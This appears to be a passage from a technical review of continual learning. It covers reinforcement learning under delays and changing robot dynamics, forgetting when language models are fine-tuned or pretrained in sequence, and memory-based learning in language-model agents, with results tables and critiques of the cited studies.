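The first sum on the right contains rewards for steps already taken, which the agent can no longer change. The second is the ordinary total multiplied by $\gamma^n$. In a long episode, the best action is therefore the same with or without the delay. It is harder to identify, because rewards from earlier actions add noise and its effect on the total is smaller. With the suite's γ of 0.99, the factor $\gamma^n$ is 0.90 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.37 for 100.

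Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their agents could eventually link a late reward to the action that led to it, but this link was less obvious on the humanoid task. The humanoid has the most controls of the four robots and is the least stable, so it may already be falling when the reward for a good step arrives.

### Changing bodies and limited data

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested changing dynamics by training D4PG on unchanged robots, then altering one physical property at a time, such as pole length or foot friction. In many cases the trained policy failed completely.

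They then changed a property during training, setting a new value for every episode. The values either varied randomly within a range or drifted upwards and then returned to the minimum, like equipment that wears out and is replaced. The narrowest range for the pole was 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal length, and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0 times. Wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks. The properties changed much more often than friction did in the plasticity experiments with the simulated ant.

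The test of limited data measures how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning. If the best known policy earns R* per episode and the agent needs K episodes to reach that level, earning $R_i$ in episode i, its normalised regret is

$$\frac{1}{R^*}\Big[K R^* - \sum_{i=0}^{K} R_i\Big].$$

An agent that averages 60% of the best score over the 500 episodes before it reaches that score has a regret of 200, equivalent to losing 200 perfect episodes. DMPO had higher regret than D4PG on every task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues contradict themselves about which algorithm was more stable after reaching the best score. They describe DMPO as less stable on every task except the cart in their results section, but as significantly more stable in their conclusion. The printed formula may have caused the confusion, because it counts good episodes, although the text describes it as counting bad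 ones.

In a related test, an agent had to learn entirely from logs recorded by policies that had reached about 75% of full performance. D4PG learned nothing useful. An algorithm designed for fixed logs performed decently on the two-legged and four-legged robots but failed on the other two tasks. It did about as well with the smallest dataset as with one five times as large. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suspect that even the smallest dataset was large enough not to limit performance, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning from scarce data.

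### All the stressors at once

The suite also combines most of the stressors at three levels. The table gives the main settings.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps for which each action lasts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise in actions and in observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
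| Chance that a sensor sticks, or drops out | 1%, for 1 step | 5%, for 5 steps | 10%, for 10 steps |
| Meaningless extra sensor readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Pole length (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

The walking robots had changes in leg length or joint damping in place of pole length. These are D4PG's average scores:

| Task | No stressors | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
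| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did somewhat worse at the easy level, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the easy tasks surprisingly difficult because each stressor at that level left performance near optimal when they applied it alone.

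This doesn't show that the stressors made each other worse. Nine of them are active at the easy level, because actions there last one step, as normal. If each stressor alone left 95% of the score and the losses multiplied, the agent would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%. D4PG kept 56% on the cart, 52% on the two-legged walker and 79% on the four-legged robot, which losses of between 3% and 7% per stressor would produce. On the humanoid task it kept only 11%, which would require a loss of about 22% per stressor. Either the stressors made each other worse there, or some of them were already harmful alone. The second explanation is plausible, since reward delay and action noise affected D4PG more on the humanoid than elsewhere.

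One clear reason to expect extra harm is that, according to Lee and colleagues, delays in observing, computing and acting add up, and only their total matters for decisions. The easy level combines an observation delay of 3 steps with an action delay of 3 steps, so the agent reacts 6 steps late. The single-stressor result for a 6-step delay, which was worse than the result for 3 steps, is therefore the better starting point for predicting the combined score. At the hard level, the total delay is 18 steps. The paper plots the separate results as curves without printing their values, and it does not test the stressors in pairs, so the remaining interactions are uncertain.

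### Learning methods that allow for delay

Alves Neto groups methods for handling delays into five families. The first adds a fixed list of past actions to the state. The second avoids that list by giving the policy a recurrent network that learns what to remember, but this takes more memory and computation to train. The third predicts the present state from old observations. It needs less experience, but small errors can accumulate over a long delay. The fourth trains on many different delays, and the fifth adds explicit safety constraints.

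Most methods assume that the delay is constant. Over a network, however, it can vary, and observations can arrive out of order. Lee and colleagues propose the conservative agent, which holds every observation until the longest possible delay has passed since it was made. All observations then have the same age, so any method for constant delays will work.

They combined this with belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), which limits how much harder the enlarged state makes learning. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In BPQL, only the actor receives the enlarged state. The critic is needed only for training, which can wait until the missing observations have arrived, so it can estimate each action's value from the original state alone.

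Lee and colleagues tested this method on six simulated robots with random delays. The table shows average scores, scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), running without delay. The first row is calculated from the published returns.

| Method | Delays up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which ignores delay | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
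| DC/AC, which uses the enlarged state | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Delayed-SAC, which predicts the present state | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Conservative BPQL | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The comparison exaggerates how badly ordinary SAC copes with delay, because this version did nothing whenever no new observation was ready. The averages also don't show that conservative BPQL did poorly in the simplest task, balancing a pole with delays of up to 20 steps. It scored only 0.58, while Delayed-SAC, which relies on prediction, scored 0.97 because there was little to predict.

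A 20-step delay also lasts longer for some robots than for others. It is one second for the ant, whose steps last 0.05 seconds, but only 0.16 seconds for the two-legged walker. The walker still scored lower at that delay, 0.30 compared with the ant's 0.61.

A conservative agent that always waits for the longest possible delay wastes time if most delays are short. When delays are spread evenly between 1 and 20 steps, the average is 10.5 steps, but this agent always acts on observations that are 20 steps old. If the longest delays are rare, almost every decision is later than it needs to be.

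### Preparing for several delays at once

Wikman and colleagues avoid the wait by letting the agent prepare for several delays at once. Their method, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), works as follows:

1. The robot sends an observation with a time stamp.
2. The agent sends back a table of actions. The first row is for a reply that arrives one step after the observation, the second for one that arrives after two steps, and so on.
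3. A buffer next to the robot measures the actual delay and selects the matching row.
4. If no newer reply arrives in time, the robot continues along that row.

To choose suitable actions, the agent has to predict the robot's state at the moment each row would take effect. That state depends on which of the agent's earlier actions the robot will have carried out by then. ACDA estimates which ones by assuming that the agent's previous replies took as long as the one it is preparing, which works when delays change slowly.

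Wikman and colleagues measured 100,000 delays over WiFi in a university library and replayed them in simulation. The table shows the best average return each method reached during training.

| Robot | SAC | BPQL | VDPO | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 2,347 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 939 | 1,008 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 3,209 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 1,797 | 3,203 |
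| Two-legged walker | 514 | 995 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

BPQL and VDPO, another method for constant delays, had to act as if every delay were the longest possible. This hurt performance enough that BPQL did slightly worse than SAC, which made no allowance for delay, on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because an engineer could give them a shorter assumed delay and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. When Wikman and colleagues allowed this, ACDA was still the best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern.

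### Which of the suite's findings still hold

Observation and action delays still greatly harm algorithms that ignore them, as the SAC results confirm. Delays also harm algorithms that account for them, but less. Conservative BPQL loses about 9% of its score with delays of up to 5 steps and about half with delays of up to 20. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that the performance of every method it tested, including its own, declined consistently as the delay grew from 0 to 4 steps in 12 fast-moving simulated environments.

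The humanoid no longer stands out in the results for Conservative BPQL, which scored 0.97 on it with delays of up to 5 steps. With delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 0.32, about the same as on the two-legged walker. Lee and colleagues used a different version of the humanoid from the one in the 2020 results, so the comparison is only approximate.

It is less clear whether newer algorithms also tolerate late rewards. Lee and colleagues delay rewards and observations together, so they don't measure the effect of reward delay alone. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) does the same, so that an undelayed reward doesn't reveal information about a state the agent has not yet seen. The combined result is mainly evidence about D4PG and DMPO. Wikman and colleagues added a little noise to their delays, but no sensor failures or changes to the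 robots' bodies.

### Delay on physical robots

A physical robot's environment keeps changing while its computer calculates. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (2025) compared two ways of training a Franka Emika Panda robot arm. In the synchronous setup, the computer alternated between choosing actions and updating the network, which slowed its responses. In the asynchronous setup, it did both at the same time, and the agents learned faster and earned significantly more reward. An agent that responded faster also did better than one that responded more slowly but made more updates. Similarly, simple replay outperformed slower methods when images kept arriving in a continuous stream.

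Large models add another delay because they can take longer to produce an action than the interval between actions. Running several copies in parallel makes an action available at every step, but *RT-HCP* (2025) points out that slower models need more parallel calculations, and a robot's onboard computer can run only a limited number. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) describes an alternative, residual reinforcement learning, in which a small, fast network uses the current state to correct the large model's actions at every step.

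*DelayOPSD* (2026) measured the effect of a delay of about 0.2 seconds on a real robot arm. Each method was tested 50 times on each of two tasks, Drawer and Basket. The simplest safe option is to hold the arm still during every calculation. With this method, successful attempts took 42.1 seconds on Drawer and 39.2 on Basket. When the arm kept moving, with no other adjustment for the delay, they took 31.3 and 29.4 seconds, but the success rate on Basket fell by 10 percentage points.

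The paper's method trains the delayed policy to imitate a version that acts without delay. It was as fast as simply letting the arm move, and its success rate was 24 percentage points higher on Drawer and 8 points higher on Basket. The Basket evidence is weak because, with 50 trials, the difference is only four successes. A competing method, RTC, took 0.41 seconds per calculation, about twice as long as the others, which added to the delay it had to compensate for.

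## Updating language models in sequence

In most forgetting experiments on image classifiers, the network has learned only what the experimenter trained it to do, so testing all of it is simple. A language model already has a very wide range of abilities before its first update, and an update can damage one that nobody thinks to retest.

The model gets these abilities from pretraining on a huge collection of text. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the loss

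$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

After pretraining, developers can update a language model's weights in two main ways. In continual pretraining, they apply the pretraining loss to newer text. In sequential fine-tuning, they train the model on one task after another, usually using prompts paired with good answers. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat further training on human preferences as a separate stage. Every kind of update risks making the model forget what it learned earlier, because old and new material share the same weights.

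To test for forgetting after continual pretraining, researchers measure perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out text from earlier periods. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After fine-tuning, researchers retest the model on earlier tasks and run benchmarks of general abilities that the fine-tuning sequence did not target.

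### Eight tasks in a row

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five chat models on eight tasks, with 5,000 training examples per task. Two of the tasks involve solving arithmetic problems. The others include judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts, summarising city-council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions and simplifying German news articles.

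The table gives scores in percent for two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, before and after the whole sequence.

| General ability | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 54.6 | 41.9 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 2.1 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 49.7 | 19.5 |
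| Questions in many languages (TyDiQA) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 |

TRACE's summary measure averages the changes across these tests. For the 7B model, the average is only −2.6 points, because gains in languages and reading comprehension offset most of a 23-point loss in maths. For the 13B model, it is −13.3 points. The paper's abstract gives a lower starting score in maths for the 13B model, 28.8%, but the same final score of about 2%.

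A smaller experiment separates the effect of order from the difficulty of the tasks. With 500 examples per task, the 7B model averaged 52.3% on the eight tasks when it trained on all of them together and 23.0%, about 29 points lower, when it trained on them in sequence.

Replay worked well on the eight tasks themselves. When Wang and colleagues mixed in 10% of the earlier data and some general instructions, the 7B model's final average rose from 48.7% to 55.5%, and its scores on earlier tasks improved slightly as it learned later ones. But both model sizes still scored about 3% in maths at the end.

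LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With this method, the 13B model still scored 24.7% in maths but averaged only 28.0% on the eight tasks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Replay would therefore look better than LoRA if only the eight tasks were tested, even though LoRA did better in maths.

The form of the training answers may explain much of the loss in maths. Reasoning scores rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. The arithmetic answers were only numbers, so they may have trained the model to stop working through problems. When Wang and colleagues added reasoning written by GPT-4 to the training answers, the model's maths score was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. But they used only 500 examples per task for this method, and less training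 may also have reduced the loss.

### Ten years of web text, one month at a time

Continual pretraining instead aims to keep a model current without retraining it from scratch. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on equal numbers of tokens from each later month, for 220 or 440 billion in total.

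For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a new model from scratch about every two years, using text from all the months available by then. They trained each model on as many tokens as a 220-billion-token continual run had used by the same date. Training all seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens.

Li and colleagues varied how much old text the model replayed and how its learning rate, which sets the size of weight updates, changed over time. The repeating schedule starts every month at the same peak rate and lowers the rate from there. The falling schedule also lowers the peak from month to month. The table shows the difference in log-perplexity between each 3-billion-parameter model and the one retrained in July 2024. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity.

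| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating schedule | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Falling schedule | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Repeating schedule, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Repeating schedule, equal shares from all months | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Falling schedule, half replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
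| Falling schedule, half replay | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The falling schedule reduced forgetting, but replay reduced it far more. Too much replay slowed new learning. When every month supplied an equal share of the tokens, less than 1% of those in the last update were new. EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, helped about as much as the falling schedule. That comparison slightly favours EWC, because Li and colleagues did not count its extra computation.

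The best continual method nearly matched retraining on older text and did better on current text, using 62% less total computation. Part of its advantage on current text comes from monthly updates, whereas a retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

Retraining still performs better when computation per model is equal. A continual run of 220 billion tokens had perplexity about 3% higher on older text and 2% higher on current text than the retrained models. Continual training saves computation because it avoids starting again seven times. A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens. That model scored 50.6% on a set of 22 general tests, while the continual runs of 440 billion tokens scored between 48.8% and 50.1%.

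The right amount of replay also depends on the subject. Half replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and is newer than much of the replayed text. Half replay also helped with mathematics questions but hurt with general programming questions, where good answers change faster. These results fit Kumar and colleagues' argument that a learner with limited computation should forget what is no longer useful.

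### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods at similar levels of success on a new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They then retested it on six general benchmarks. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the model improved on the new task, its general scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning,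 most sharply in the maths experiment. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when they retested it on opening and closing drawers.

The two training losses show where the methods differ. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Then

$$L_{\text{supervised}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\ln \pi(y|x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{reinforcement}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\ln \pi(y|x)\big].$$

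Supervised training uses answers from a fixed source, $\pi_\beta$. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that it draws answers from the model itself. It weights each answer by A, which measures the answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. It therefore tends to strengthen good answers that the model was already likely to give, whereas a fixed source may supply equally good answers that the model would almost never give.

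Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far the model has moved by its KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, averaged over prompts from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right].$$

Suppose a model is shown an image of an even digit and must name any even digit. The table shows how two equally accurate models can differ.

| Answer | Original model | After reweighting its own answers | After training on the label "8" |
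|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| 8 | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
| 7 (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. A similar curve accounted for 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting less well, accounting for 58% of the variation even when the changes were weighted by importance to the old task, as in EWC.

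They then tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary. For the digit task, they calculated the set of correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On science questions, they compared methods with and without wrong answers as negative examples. Methods that used the model's own answers forgot less with or without negative examples, so negative examples do not explain the advantage.

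They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the closest successful model as measured by KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the proof doesn't directly cover the version that best predicted forgetting. The difference mattered little in the small network, where the swapped version still accounted for 93% of the variation.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting elsewhere?

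Later results support the value of on-policy answers more clearly than they support the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and that supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-learning run reduced forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, so a linear fit would account for 27% of the variation.

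*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found, on one dataset, a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and how much a model forgot about following instructions. On another, a larger divergence often went with less forgetting. Each correlation used only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results are weak evidence against KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting, and they do not confirm that it works as one.

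Forgetting depends on the training target as well as the training method. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose old and new behaviours form two separate clusters of answers. Supervised training on new answers alone eventually removes all probability from the old cluster. If a share λ of the training answers comes from the old cluster, the best fit gives that cluster probability λ. The reinforcement-learning version also keeps the old behaviour, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour.

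*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that this comparison therefore depends on the targets as well as the objectives. This criticism does not apply directly to Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, where the reward depended only on success at the new task. But their supervised baseline did not replay old data, so the results do not show whether reinforcement learning would beat well-designed replay.

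*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added approximate replay and a penalty on KL divergence to LoRA fine-tuning. With a weak penalty, the models learned new tasks as well as they did with standard fine-tuning and, on average, forgot less than a seventh as much. A stronger penalty almost eliminated forgetting but slightly slowed new learning.

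### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach keeps most of the weights fixed. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer in place of one ordinary layer. The memory has a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For every token, each of four lookups finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the input and combines their values.

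Updating every slot that the model uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues select slots that are unusually active on the new material:

1. They record which slots the model uses in 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.
2. They count how often it uses each slot in the new batch.
3. They multiply a slot's share of the new batch's lookups by $\ln\big((1000+1)/(b+1)\big)$, where b is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot.
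4. They update the values of the highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else.

A slot that gets 1% of the new lookups and appears in nine of 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.01 × ln(1001/10) = 0.046. A slot that gets 3% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, so it stays unchanged even though the new batch uses it more.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch containing rewordings of a single fact. The researchers then retested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three had learned the new facts about equally well. Sparse memory fine-tuning achieved this by updating only 500 memory slots per batch.

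The comparison between the memory model and the ordinary one is confounded, because the memory model started with a higher score and Lin and colleagues used a different update rule for it. They report that it still forgot less when all methods used the same rule. In a cleaner comparison within the memory model, updating only the selected slots taught it about as much as updating every slot it used, and did less damage. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining and also found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged maths performance.

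### A model that teaches itself from examples

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use these examples without training the model to copy them directly:

1. The model answers a question without seeing the example. This copy is the student.
2. A second copy, the teacher, gets the same question with an example answer in its prompt.
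3. For every token in the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next tokens.
4. It updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move slowly towards the student's.

The student learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher stays fairly close to the original model. On a tool-use task, its KL divergence from that model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

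In a test of new facts, the model learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. With self-distillation, it got 89% of answers correct in every detail, compared with 80% with supervised fine-tuning and 9% with continual pretraining on articles about the disasters. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% with self-distillation and 80% with supervised fine-tuning. The original model scored 91% and 100% on the two tests when it always had the correct article in its prompt, so training the model on the facts was not clearly better than letting it look them up.

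When the model was trained on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier skills, while with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as training moved to the next.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. The published comparisons include methods that try to restore old abilities after fine-tuning, but not plain replay with the same computation. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 14 billion. Small models apparently learn too little from the example in the prompt to be useful teachers.

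A teacher can also add unnecessary changes. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) divides the possible answers into two groups and shows that KL divergence grows if the teacher changes the relative probabilities within each group, even when each group's total probability stays the same. The paper concludes that this causes more forgetting, but that assumes KL divergence predicts forgetting, which the evidence only partly supports.

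### Lost knowledge or lost access

A lower score on an old task may mean that the weights no longer contain the relevant knowledge, or that the model no longer uses it when prompted. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call the second case spurious forgetting. In controlled experiments with artificial data, they found that the first few updates on a new task can disrupt how the model applies its knowledge to an old one. Freezing the bottom layers substantially improved performance in four continual-learning settings.

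The scoring method can add to the confusion. *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses TRACE, explains that on four of the benchmark's eight tasks, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. A model that gives the right answer but adds an explanation gets no credit. Changing the prompt or accepting equivalent answers is therefore a sensible first test.

An experimenter can check whether a model still holds old knowledge by retraining it briefly on a few old examples and testing it on others. If a model seems to have forgotten 500 people's birthplaces, and training on 50 of them also restores the other 450, the weights must have kept those facts, because one person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier studies in which new prompts or brief retraining recovered lost performance, and concludes that accuracy at a single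 point cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

A third test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the old information from the network's internal activity. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it to answer.

Slow relearning may reflect lost plasticity or a learned tendency to avoid the old behavior, rather than lost knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of its rules. Longer fine-tuning made the missing rules slower to relearn, even when linear probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the networks' tendency to avoid those rules.

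The evidence from TRACE is mixed on whether models lose their maths ability or only change how they answer. Models kept more of this ability when trained on answers with explanations, which suggests that some of the loss came from a changed way of answering. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers without explanations. Its answers became about 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. But TRACE's maths test included eight worked examples in the prompt, and the 13B model still scored only 2%. If the model still had the skill, the examples were not enough to bring it out, and brief retraining would be a better test.

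### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later updates can weaken this training too, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on maths, film-review sentiment or code, and both became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper treats this change as a form of catastrophic forgetting and adapts continual-learning methods to prevent it.

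It remains uncertain why later training can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations: safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, depend on a small part of the weights, or give way to the much larger influence of pretraining. If the first explanation is right, the model may stop refusing harmful requests while still being able to recognise them. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) makes a similar claim about forgetting in general, arguing that many apparent losses affect only the start of an answer and are easy to reverse.

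TRACE did not find this problem. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare LLaMA-2-Chat's answers before and after training on the eight tasks, it rated most pairs as equally safe. But the test used only 178 prompts, all about hateful speech, so it could easily have missed weaker refusals of other requests. A developer who updates a model should rerun a broad set of safety tests even if the new training data look harmless.

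## Language-model agents that learn while their environment changes

A language model can also learn without changing its weights, which avoids the forgetting that weight updates cause. A language-model agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a database query or editing a file, and reading the results. If the software around the model saves some of these results and includes them in later prompts, the agent can improve with experience.

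### How an agent learns with fixed weights

A model's response depends on its weights and on its context, meaning all the text it receives before responding. The context of an agent without memory contains only the current task. An agent with memory also receives material from earlier tasks. The harness, which is the software around the model, manages this in a loop:

1. It combines the new task with stored material and passes both to the model.
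2. The model chooses actions and reads their results until it submits an answer.
3. The environment returns feedback, such as a score or an error message.
4. The harness saves some or all of this record for later tasks.

The simplest method in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full conversation history and cuts it only when it becomes too long for the model to read. The notepad method instead keeps a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 extracts short memories at every step and retrieves the ten most relevant when the agent needs them. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, keep one long conversation and automatically condense it as it grows.

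A notepad loses whatever the model doesn't write down, while a retrieval system may store the right fact but fail to find it. Keeping the full history in context preserves everything that fits, including facts that are no longer true.

### A database that changes halfway

Continual Learning Bench has six tasks with 301 problems in total. Each task is a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that the agent can work out from experience. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews.

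The agent gets no description of the database, which has ten tables covering office products, electronics and musical instruments. The column names are obscure abbreviations. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two groups, and some columns are decoys, such as an outdated average rating.

The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it answers correctly after q queries, its reward is

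$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}.$$

It earns nothing if its answer is wrong or it exceeds the limit.

One task is to count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent that has to find them first might need three queries and score 0.80. Memory adds little to the score here. It adds much more when the agent would otherwise have failed, because a correct answer scores 0.53 even after seven queries and a failure scores zero.

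After question 20, a migration reorganises the database. This is a form of concept drift, because the same question may now need a different query. Some changes are easy to miss. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains, so an old query still runs and returns outdated prices. The review dates for musical instruments move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original values disappear. A new table replaces the table of product attributes, which is renamed and loses some of its rows.

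The agent must therefore discard some of what it has learned and keep the rest. For example, electronics prices may have changed, but the abbreviations that stayed the same are still useful.

### Separating learning from ability

A strong model may do well from the first question without learning anything, and rewards can rise simply because later questions are easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system a second time without memory, so that it meets every problem as if it were the first. This run serves the same purpose as the frozen model in tests of adaptation. Gain is the difference between the two rewards on the same problem:

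$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{without}}.$$

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so the benchmark also divides the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made. If $\bar r$ is an average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average, normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with experience}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

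On the database task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.053 points over the 40 questions. This was 13.853 more than it earned without memory, so its score without memory was 8.200. Out of a maximum of 1 point per question, it averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. Its normalised gain is therefore (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%.

The true share of achievable learning is probably higher, because an agent could reach the maximum only by answering every question correctly without running any queries, which even a perfect learner could hardly do. If every question needed at least one query, the maximum would be 0.933 and the normalised gain would be 47.6%.

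### Full history did as well as dedicated memory

The table shows normalised gain in percent for all 12 systems, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them. The database column is calculated from the published totals.

| Memory method | Model | All six tasks | Database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 43.6 |
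| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 36.2 |
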